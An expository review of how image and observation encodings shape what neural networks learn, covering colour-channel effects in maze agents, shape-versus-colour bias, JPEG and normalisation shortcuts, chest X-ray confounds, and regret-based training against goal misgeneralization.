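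The channel explanation did not account for why far more agents chose the green line over the gem than chose the red line. If agents had picked a channel at random, the two tests should have given similar results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed across the three channels and so make objects easier to detect in some channels than in others. When they trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The textures had apparently influenced the agents' choice of channel, even though they gave no information about where the goal was.

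### What the regression leaves unexplained

If the choice of channel explains the choice of object, agents that favour a green line over a red one should also favour the yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on the black-background agents. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. In a regression, the green-line preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the gem preference (R² = 0.56). The researchers describe the relationship as reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

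Measurement noise can't account for much of the other 44%, since with 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of this 44% may come from fitting a straight line to preferences that level off near 20% and 80%. Agents probably also differ in how much they respond to shape. In the toy model, the gem's lead over the red line is $w_g - s$, so two agents with the same channel weights can make different choices if their shape bonuses differ.

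Agent-8894, an outlier named after its random seed, fits this explanation. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. In the toy model, the first preference requires $w_g > ½$ and the second requires $s > w_g$, so its shape bonus $s$ must be more than half the score for a full colour match. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape and given less weight to its colour.

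Other parts of the image may matter too. Agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some of their ability to navigate, while those that preferred green did not, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent. The study used each agent's choices to infer which channel it relied on. Blanking one channel at a time, or inspecting the first-layer weights, would test the explanation more directly.

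### A single channel did not settle the goal

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one channel, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose the line and half chose the gem. The researchers could not explain this split.

The toy model suggests an untested explanation. A red line has a green value of zero, so reaching it teaches the agent nothing about how to weigh green. The yellow line then scores $1 + w_g + s$ and the red gem scores 1, so the agent prefers the line whenever $w_g$ is above $-s$. The value of $w_g$ depends on the random start and on whatever the agent has learned from other green parts of the image. Agents trained on red provide some evidence of such learning. They reached a red line before a green or blue one in more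 than 80% of mazes, which is more often than they would if they were indifferent to the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may treat green and blue lines as walls.

If this is right, removing the tie between channels during training isn't enough to determine the goal. The agent still responds in some way to a channel that was inactive at the goal, and a test object can trigger that response.

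Grey backgrounds gave a more expected result. A pure-coloured line stands out from grey in all three channels, and the difference between the red-line and green-line tests disappeared. However, many more agents lost their ability to navigate in the tests.

### Rare goals and random seeds

A white line has equal values in all three channels, which gives an agent more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on this task with black backgrounds and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Most of the unusual agents they found are easy to describe in terms of channels. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference between white and yellow lines, which differ only in the blue channel, so they apparently ignored blue. Agent-2505 navigated well in every test and had no colour preference. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were in single-channel colours.

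Agent-439 is harder to explain. It was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Its preference was strong over 1,000 mazes, so it is not the kind of noise seen in another agent's circular preference (cyan over yellow over purple over cyan), which Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss as a statistical artefact. The search covered many measurements, so some oddities are likely to be chance. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a study with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including such an agent.

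Image classifiers also vary with the seed, but less. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They showed each copy an object, a second object of the same shape and a third of the same colour, and measured whether the network represented the second or the third as more similar to the first. The copies had almost identical accuracy, and on average they chose the shape match 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That is two or three of the test set's 50 image triples, though Ritter and colleagues call the variation large. All 15 networks favoured shape, whereas in the maze the seed could reverse the choice. The linear model of competing cues would suggest this difference, since red and green were exactly tied in the maze, while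 ImageNet's labels mostly follow shape.

Variation between runs can also mislead researchers who compare training methods. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three reinforcement-learning runs under each of two reward objectives. Results varied more between runs than between objectives, and one estimated effect changed sign depending on the seed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), language models fine-tuned on the same data with three seeds differed somewhat more in their cognitive biases than in their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but averaging over the seeds recovered stable trends.

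*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training agents so that separate runs produce similar behaviour as well as high reward. That would make results easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't by itself make agents learn the intended goal, since one hundred agents that all search for the green channel and ignore a red line are also consistent.

### Maze agents that follow shape

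Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced generalisation more than colour did. Their agents received an 8×8 maze as a 128×128 RGB image and learned to reach an object in it. In training the object was red, blue or black, and its shape was a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The tests added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They analysed 108 agents, some trained on one goal and others on two in succession.

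Averaging each agent's object scores by colour and by shape showed that the cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest of any colour or shape used in training. The maze walls were also black, so an agent couldn't locate a black goal by its colour alone. An agent trained on a red cross mainly followed the cross shape, but one trained on a red diamond mainly followed red.

To predict such differences, Brown and Young describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten flags, one for each colour and shape, and model its value to the agent as

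$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w.$$

Here $w$ is a list of ten numbers that represent what the agent has learned, and $S$ is the saliency matrix, a 10×10 table that is the same for every agent. Simulated training adjusts $w$ until the value of the training goal reaches a fixed level. The matrix determines how fast each colour or shape gains value and how much training on one raises or lowers the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the matrix to the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

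If $w$ starts at zero, training on a goal $\phi_g$ gives another object $\phi'$ this fraction of the goal's value:

$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi_g)} = \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}.$$

The matrix $SS^{\top}$ measures how similar two features are in their effect on training. These are some of its fitted entries:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
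| Red | 4.52 | −0.48 | −0.41 | 0.35 |
| Blue | −0.48 | 4.84 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| Cross | −0.41 | −0.13 | 8.88 | −0.79 |
| Diamond | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.79 | 3.50 |

Suppose an agent trained on a red cross is offered a blue cross and a red diamond. The denominator is the sum of the four entries that pair red and cross with themselves and each other, 4.52 + 8.88 − 0.41 − 0.41 ≈ 12.6. The numerator for the blue cross, which pairs blue and cross with red and cross, is about 7.9. For the red diamond, it is about 3.7. The blue cross gets 63% of the training goal's value and the red diamond 29%, so the agent should choose the blue cross. This matches the observed preference for shape.

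The same calculation is less successful for an agent trained on a red diamond. It gives a red cross and a blue diamond 42% each, although the agent clearly favoured red. Overall, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs. That fell to 79% when Brown and Young ignored how often agents reached neither object.

The model also accounts for effects of training order. If an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the red cross already has 42% of the target value when the second stage begins, so there is less left to learn. After both stages, the predicted value of a blue cross is 20% of the target, compared with 63% for an agent trained on the red cross alone. Brown and Young observed this pattern in their agents. When two successive goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained value and the new one gained much less than it would have otherwise.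 Gradient starvation is similar, except that an easier cue, rather than an earlier lesson, reduces learning about other features.

The saliency matrix summarises how one kind of network behaved with one encoding, but it doesn't explain why a cross is more salient than a diamond. If the encoding matters, the matrix should change when the encoding does, so comparing matrices across encodings is a useful way to measure an encoding's effect.

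### What could reconcile the two studies

No experiment has isolated why colour channels dominated in one set of mazes and shape dominated in the other. Resolution is an unlikely explanation, because each square is about 13 pixels wide in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze and 16 in Brown and Young's. Resolution could matter more in the original experiment, where each square is only two pixels wide.

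Chance could account for part of the difference. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed and argue that their many combinations of goals partly make up for this. But they measured the relative strength of colours and shapes on agents with a single training goal and no distractor. Three colours and four shapes allow only 12 such goals, so each shape's average comes from at most three agents and each colour's from four. Results from 100 seeds per condition show how much individual agents can differ. To explain the whole pattern, however, chance would have to favour shape across most of the 12 goals.

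Brown and Young attribute the pattern to convolutional networks, which earlier work had found to favour shape over colour. But that work doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. Feinman and Lake tested a convolutional network before training in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), and it matched objects by colour 42% of the time, by shape 38% and by texture 20%. It learned to favour shape when trained on labels that followed shape, and learned to favour colour, from less data, when the labels followed colour. On one of their two test sets, the networks that Ritter and colleagues studied also had no clear shape preference at the start of training.

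Feinman and Lake also report, in a footnote and without figures, that the encoding affected a network's preference before any training. When they drew texture into the red, green and blue channels, an untrained network already favoured shape, so they stored texture in a separate fourth channel.

Object design may also matter. A thin diagonal line and a gem differ in size as well as shape, and Brown and Young used neither. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), image models chose shape over texture 90% to 100% of the time when the shapes were small, and 60% to 100% when they were largest. Removing the background texture gave every model a preference for shape. Those tests concern texture rather than colour, but they show that a measured "shape preference" depends partly on the objects' size and background.

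The background is the most promising explanation, because it changes which channels carry an object. Brown and Young's appendix describes black walls and a grey agent but doesn't name the floor's colour. The floor can't be black, or agents couldn't tell it from the walls. If it is white, a red object stands out because its green and blue values are missing:

| Object's colour | Channels where it stands out on black | Channels where it stands out on white |
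|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Green, blue |
| Green | Green | Red, blue |
| Blue | Blue | Red, green |
| Yellow | Red, green | Blue |
| Black | None | Red, green, blue |

On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross appear in different channels. On a white floor, both appear as the same dark cross in the green channel, so an agent that learns to find one through that channel will also find the other. The agent would seem to follow shape, but its behaviour would again depend on the channel it used.

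The fitted saliency matrix partly supports this idea. Training on black raises the value of red, green and blue, as the shared channels would suggest. But training on red slightly lowers the value of blue, which a simple count of shared channels wouldn't predict. In the fit, the effect of whatever all coloured objects have in common may be attributed to their shapes rather than their colours.

Repeating the yellow-line experiment on a white floor would be a good test of the channel explanation. Yellow would then stand out only in the blue channel, where yellow, red and green lines all look the same. If the explanation is right, the split between agents that favour red lines and those that favour green ones should mostly disappear, and even a small sensitivity to shape should lead agents to choose either line over a yellow gem. At 40 minutes a run, training 100 agents would take about 67 GPU-hours.

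## Normalising, resizing and compressing images

A program drew the maze images, so their colours were exact. A photograph goes through more steps before it reaches a network, and each step makes some cues easier or harder to use. A camera usually saves the picture as a JPEG file. Software then decodes the file into pixels, resizes and crops the picture, sometimes adjusts its contrast, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation.

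| Step | Cues it weakens | Cues it strengthens or creates |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression and decoding | Fine texture, fine colour detail | Faint patterns that depend on the compression settings |
| Shrinking | Thin lines, small objects, fine texture | Traces that depend on the original size |
| Random cropping | The outline of a whole object | Texture, which survives in almost any crop |
| Local contrast adjustment | Differences in exposure | Faint detail, including noise |
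| Standardising over the dataset | Channels that vary a lot | Channels that vary little |
| Standardising within each image | Overall brightness, contrast and tint | Noise in nearly uniform images |

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. A quality setting controls the rounding. Many files also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling). Decoding can't restore what the rounding removed. Shrinking an image can also remove a cue completely, as it did with the red line in many of the original mazes.

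### Two ways to standardise

Let $x_{n,c,i}$ be the value of pixel $i$ in channel $c$ of image $n$. Standardising over a dataset gives

$$x'_{n,c,i} = \frac{x_{n,c,i} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $c$ over all pixels in all training images. Normalising within an image uses that image's own mean $m_{n,c}$ and standard deviation $s_{n,c}$:

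$$x''_{n,c,i} = \frac{x_{n,c,i} - m_{n,c}}{s_{n,c}}.$$

Suppose a training set has two classes of greyscale images with four pixels each. Class A images are dark and have a dark-light-dark-light pattern. Class B images are bright and have the opposite pattern. The dataset's mean pixel value is 110 and its standard deviation is about 51. A third image, used only for testing, combines A's pattern with B's brightness.

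| Image | Raw pixels | Standardised over the dataset | Normalised within the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 50, 70, 50, 70 | −1.18, −0.78, −1.18, −0.78 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Class B | 170, 150, 170, 150 | 1.18, 0.78, 1.18, 0.78 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Test image | 150, 170, 150, 170 | 0.78, 1.18, 0.78, 1.18 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |

After the first method, a network can separate the classes by average brightness alone. Brightness differs from the dataset's mean by 50 grey levels and the pattern by only 10. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero would therefore give brightness 25/26, or 96%, of the influence and put the test image in class B. After the second method, every image has an average brightness of zero, so only the pattern is left, and the same model would put the test image in class A.

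Normalising within an image prevents a network from using brightness as a shortcut, but also from using it when it matters, such as to tell day from night. The method also removes differences in contrast between images, so an image with the pixels 90, 130, 90, 130 comes out the same as the class A image. In a picture of clear sky, $s_{n,c}$ is tiny, so dividing by it turns faint noise into a strong pattern.

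Standardising over a dataset loses no information, since anyone who knows the mean and standard deviation can reverse it. It changes the relative scales of the channels, but only slightly for ordinary photographs. The usual standard deviations for ImageNet are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the squared scales change by less than 5% relative to each other. The change can be large in artificial images, where one channel may hardly vary. This could affect what a network learns first, because Li and colleagues found that networks start with the features that vary most. In their coloured digits, colour accounted for about a quarter of all pixel variance.

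### Puzzles with unintended solutions

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a puzzle made from unlabelled images, and researchers then reuse what it has learned for another task, such as finding objects. The puzzle serves only to train the network for that task, so a cue that lets the network solve it without learning about objects is a shortcut. Researchers found several such cues in how they prepared the images.

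Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to take two patches from a photograph and predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one at random so that the network couldn't simply follow a line from one to the other. The network learned to use colour fringes caused by the lens instead. A lens focuses different wavelengths differently, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the image. The mismatch leaves green and magenta fringes that vary across the frame. A network that locates both patches by their fringes can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

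Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they saw that patches the network treated as similar came from the same part of the frame, whatever they showed. To confirm it, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's accuracy because it uses only the network's best images.

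Their first remedy removes the green–magenta direction, $a = (-1, 2, -1)$, from the colour $x$ of every pixel:

$$x' = x - \frac{a \cdot x}{a \cdot a}\, a.$$

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes the lighter grey (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Red and blue remain distinct. This remedy raised the error on the best 10% of images to 0.321, removing a little more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. The second remedy replaces two of the three channels in each patch, chosen at random, with faint noise, so the network has no second channel to compare. The two remedies gave similar results when Doersch and colleagues reused the networks to detect objects.

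Both remedies also discard colour that a later task might need. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes a milder remedy, which converts the image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour and then reduces the spatial detail of the colour alone. This preserves broad patterns of colour and fine detail in lightness.

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut each photograph into nine tiles, shuffled them, and trained a network to identify the shuffle from a fixed list. Neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast, which helps to put them in order. To remove this cue, they normalised every tile separately. They also left random gaps between tiles, and disrupted the colour fringes by shifting the colour channels slightly against each other. Then they measured what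 happened without each precaution:

| Precaution left out | Accuracy on the puzzle | Score on object detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6% |
| Separate normalisation | 90% | 43.5% |
| Gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7% |
| Colour shifts | 89% | 51.1% |

The normalisation comparison changed only the encoding and kept the same photographs, puzzle and network. Leaving out normalisation raised the puzzle score by only 2 points but lowered the detection score by 9. Leaving out the gaps raised the puzzle score by 10 points but lowered the detection score less. Performance on the training task was therefore a poor guide to how harmful a shortcut was.

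Noroozi and Favaro report one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the small loss from leaving out the colour shifts is uncertain. The large effect of normalisation may also be specific to their puzzle. *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum* (2020), which uses four tiles instead of nine, reports that normalising the tiles separately made no difference to the features learned.

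*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains a network to match two random crops of the same photograph from among thousands of other crops. Crops of the same photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms, which count how often each pixel value occurs, are enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that networks would use this shortcut, so they randomly distorted the colours of each crop.

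Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of full strength to full strength raised the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the learned features from 59.6% to 63.2%. In ordinary training with labels, the same increase lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. A colour cue that is a shortcut for matching crops can be useful evidence for naming objects, so the best colour encoding depends on the task.

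Random distortion leaves colour in the image but makes it less predictive, whereas blurring or greying every image mainly makes colour less available to the model. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction and points out that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut.

### Cropping and texture

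Image classifiers often classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and cropping is one reason. Standard training takes a random crop of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it to a fixed size. A small crop may show a cat's fur but not its outline.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared random crops with centre crops, using the same ImageNet photographs and labels. Centre crops raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of the other three networks by 5 to 9 points. The share of ResNet-50's answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7% to 16.3%, and the share that matched the texture fell from 48.4% to 41.1%.

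Training on centre crops instead of random crops also cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 70.7%. Part of that loss may come from less varied training images rather than from a change in how much the network relies on texture, since random cropping produces a different version of each photograph every time.

All four networks still followed texture more often than shape. Adding random noise to half of the training images had the largest effect of any single change Hermann and colleagues tried, raising ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7% even with random crops. Blur raised it to 25.2%, while rotating the images by quarter turns made no difference. Noise and blur disturb fine detail, where much of the texture is. When they combined colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell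 to 71.1%, but accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Burgert and colleagues found that scrambling local shape harms classifiers more than smoothing texture does, which casts doubt on the label "texture bias". This finding doesn't undermine the comparison between crops, because both sets of networks were tested in the same way. They also found that models for medical images emphasise colour, while models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. Normalising colour may therefore matter more in medical imaging than for photographs of everyday objects.

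### Compression as a giveaway

A detector of AI-generated images should learn to recognise the traces that image generators leave. But *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) points out that many training collections store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images as PNGs, a lossless format. A detector can then succeed by recognising JPEG compression instead. The paper studies GenImage, a large collection in which most of the real photographs have a JPEG quality of 96.

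When they compressed the generated test images, detectors increasingly classified them as real. That could have happened because compression destroyed the generators' traces, so they repeated the test on uncompressed photographs of real faces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified these photographs as real more often the more they were compressed:

| Compression of the real photographs | Classified as real |
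|---|---|
| None (PNG) | 80.5% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100% |

These photographs contained no generator traces to destroy, and only their encoding changed between tests, so the detector must have been using compression as a cue.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors using only real photographs of quality 96, and compressed the generated images to match. This changed the data as well as the encoding, because it left out real photographs of other qualities. On test images compressed to quality 95, average accuracy across generators rose from 53.9%, barely above chance, to 67.2%.

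Image size also indicates the source. Each generator in the collection produces images of one fixed size, while real photographs vary. Resizing everything to 224×224 pixels doesn't hide the difference, because different amounts of shrinking leave different traces. A photograph 450 pixels wide shrinks by about half, but a generated image 256 pixels wide shrinks by only an eighth. Detectors did worse on real photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression test, because photographs of different sizes also differ in other ways.

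When Grommelt and colleagues matched size as well as compression, they had to cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. The exception was a drop of about 7 points in transfer from Stable Diffusion to Wukong. This fits their explanation, because the two generators produce images of the same size.

Grommelt and colleagues argue that compressing training images at random, a common remedy, only makes the real and generated classes overlap more. Real photographs that were already JPEGs are compressed twice and generated images once, which leaves a difference that a detector can learn. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) instead evaluates detectors on generated images compressed to nearly the same quality as the real ones. It also uses a collection of real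 and generated images in raw format, so detectors can't rely on JPEG traces.

### Compression traces in general-purpose models

The same traces affect networks that were not trained to detect file properties. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A linear classifier given only those numbers could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing. Its accuracy could exceed 80% for encoders trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, compared with 17% to 33% by chance.

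To find out whether the traces affected recognition, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. For some encoders, accuracy changed significantly when only the labelled images of the right class, or only those of the wrong classes, had the same compression setting as the test image. When all the labelled images had one setting and the test image had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which degrades every test image in the same way, would therefore miss most of the problem.

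Ramos and colleagues couldn't establish why the encoders had learned these traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested one explanation by recompressing ImageNet. They randomly assigned each class one of 22 combinations of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling, and varied the probability $p$ that an image received its class's combination rather than a random one. The photographs and labels stayed the same.

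As $p$ rose, ResNet-50 relied more on compression. Its accuracy improved on test images compressed by the same rule and fell on the originals. The network used compression even though a compression setting couldn't identify a class by itself, since about 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes shared each setting. When $p$ was zero, compression was almost unreadable from the network's features, and less readable than after training on the original files. The original ImageNet therefore already contains a weak link between compression and class.

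The networks that learned to use JPEG traces also became better at identifying how much an image had been resized and which company made the camera, even though the experiment hadn't linked either of these to the classes. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to faint pixel-level traces in general.

Stojnić and colleagues ran a similar experiment on camera settings, which can be linked to a photograph's subject. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers selected three training sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which this link was weak, natural or strong. A stronger link made the camera settings interfere more with the trained networks' output. Because the sets contained different photographs, this result is less conclusive than that of the compression experiment.

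They also tested remedies on the original ImageNet. Blurring images at random, which removes high spatial frequencies (the finest detail), made the network less sensitive to processing but hardly affected its sensitivity to camera settings. Combining blur with colour changes and greyscale greatly reduced both sensitivities and raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression were better at detecting generated images. However, their test follows a benchmark that, according to Grommelt and colleagues, stores real photographs as JPEGs and fakes as PNGs, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the file format.

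### Chest X-rays

Hospitals differ in their equipment, settings and patients, so the way an X-ray was made can help predict the diagnosis. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that learned to recognise which institution an image came from.

The direction of the X-ray beam is another cue. The beam usually enters through the patient's back, but often through the chest when the patient is too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that, in 112,104 X-rays, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) were more than three times as high when the beam entered through the chest. Much of this difference may be because those patients were sicker, but a model could use the beam's direction to predict the label whatever the cause.

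Some X-ray models can also identify a patient's self-reported race, which radiologists can't see in the images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) ruled out some obvious explanations. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index.

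Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether race could be identified from grey levels rather than anatomy, and found that a model could identify it from counts of grey levels alone, with no information about where the pixels were. Lotter (2024) found that view position contributes substantially to race recognition.

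If grey levels and image borders reveal race, changing the encoding might make race harder to detect. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tested three ways of preprocessing chest X-rays. The first increased contrast within small tiles of the image, the second blanked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, and the third cropped the image to a rectangle around the lungs. For each method, they trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict race from its features. They trained on X-rays from one collection and tested on that collection and another.

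| Method | Race AUC, same collection | Race AUC, other collection | Diagnosis AUC, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |
| Blanking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |

Adjusting the contrast made almost no difference, although it changes the grey levels. Sutariya and Petersen tried only one setting, and a stronger one might do more. Blanking made race harder to detect in the second collection but also harmed diagnosis. Cropping reduced race AUC by about half as much, with almost no harm to diagnosis, so Sutariya and Petersen recommend it.

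Cropping didn't make race any harder to read from the network's features in the first collection, which weakens the case for cropping. The lower score in the second collection may only mean that the race classifier transferred less well. The test also doesn't show whether a network uses race in its diagnoses. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups is a more direct measure. Sutariya and Petersen found that, with cropping, this gap fell from 0.078 to 0.068 in the second collection and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in the first.

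## What goes into a game agent's observation

The designer of a simulated game chooses every number the agent receives and can change the encoding without changing the game. Designers have less control over photographs, because the camera and file format fix much of what a photograph contains before anyone trains a network on it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) changed the encoding of a maze game and measured which goal the agents pursued.

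### Cheese on a dish

A mouse moves through a maze of 13×13 squares, about a quarter of them walls, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The maze also contains a dish, and reaching it earns nothing. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either object. In most training levels the cheese lies on the dish, so heading for the dish earns as much as heading for the cheese. In distinguishing levels the two objects lie in separate random places, so a mouse that heads for the dish usually earns nothing.

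The agent's observation is a 15×15 grid (the maze plus a border) rather than a picture, and it has 3 + D channels of 0s and 1s. One channel marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. The other D channels all mark the position of the dish. They are identical, so an agent with six of them gets no more information than an agent with one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted the task from the mazes with the yellow gem and the yellow line. Flags have no colour or shape, so with one dish channel nothing in the encoding favours either object. The researchers used six dish channels in their main experiments to get a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, and varied the number of dish channels, D, in a separate experiment.

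With one dish channel, swapping the cheese and dish channels doesn't change any level where the cheese is on the dish. If training contained only such levels, agents with different random starts should show no preference on average, by the same argument as for the unseen letters Y and Z. A few distinguishing levels could then be enough to make agents prefer the cheese. With six dish channels, the linear model of repeated cues predicts that the dish starts with 6/7 of the influence, which the distinguishing levels have to overcome.

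The agents behaved much as this predicts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They tested the agents on 256 levels in which the cheese and the dish were placed independently. With one dish channel, ordinary training was somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish channels made the agents significantly more likely to misgeneralize. With six, ordinary training needed about 1% distinguishing levels to produce agents that reliably went for the cheese.

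This is the clearest evidence that an encoding can change a learned goal. The levels, the reward and the information in the observation stayed the same, and the only change to the network was the addition of first-layer weights for the extra channels. But once about one level in a hundred separated the two objects, using six copies of the dish channel no longer determined which goal the agent learned.

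Longer training also helped. With six dish channels and 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, they were still unreliable after 1.5 billion steps. The linear model behaves similarly when a proxy cue is rarely wrong.

### Choosing levels by regret

Ordinary training can produce an agent that seeks the dish because failing in rare levels barely lowers its average reward. Suppose the total reward in a level is always between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that fails in all the distinguishing levels but plays perfectly in the rest loses at most $\alpha$ on average, which is 0.001 if one level in a thousand is distinguishing. Real training stops short of the best possible average, and if the shortfall is $\varepsilon$, it can return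 the dish-seeking agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general, but their proof shows only that such an agent is possible. The number of dish channels affects whether training actually finds it.

Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent has high regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets:

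$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best achievable value is $\gamma^{d-1}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the dish has no regret when the cheese is on it. When the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it, the regret is the full $\gamma^{d-1}$. Choosing levels by regret therefore picks out the distinguishing ones, and nobody has to know in advance that the dish is the problem.

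The simpler of the two methods tested stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between training on these and sampling new levels that might replace them. The other method, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels, for example by removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. One rare level with the cheese off the dish can then produce many similar ones.

Both methods produced agents that went for the cheese at shares of distinguishing levels where ordinary training failed, and their performance stayed about the same as D grew. The selection process also enriched training with distinguishing levels to nearly the same extent for every D. This makes sense because regret depends on what the agent does and earns, not on how the observation represents the dish. If six dish channels lead an agent to pursue the dish, its regret is high in the levels that can correct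 this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, but add that the number of channels may still affect how the agent responds to those levels.

They also prove that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable on any mixture of levels. An agent that observes the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and an agent within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

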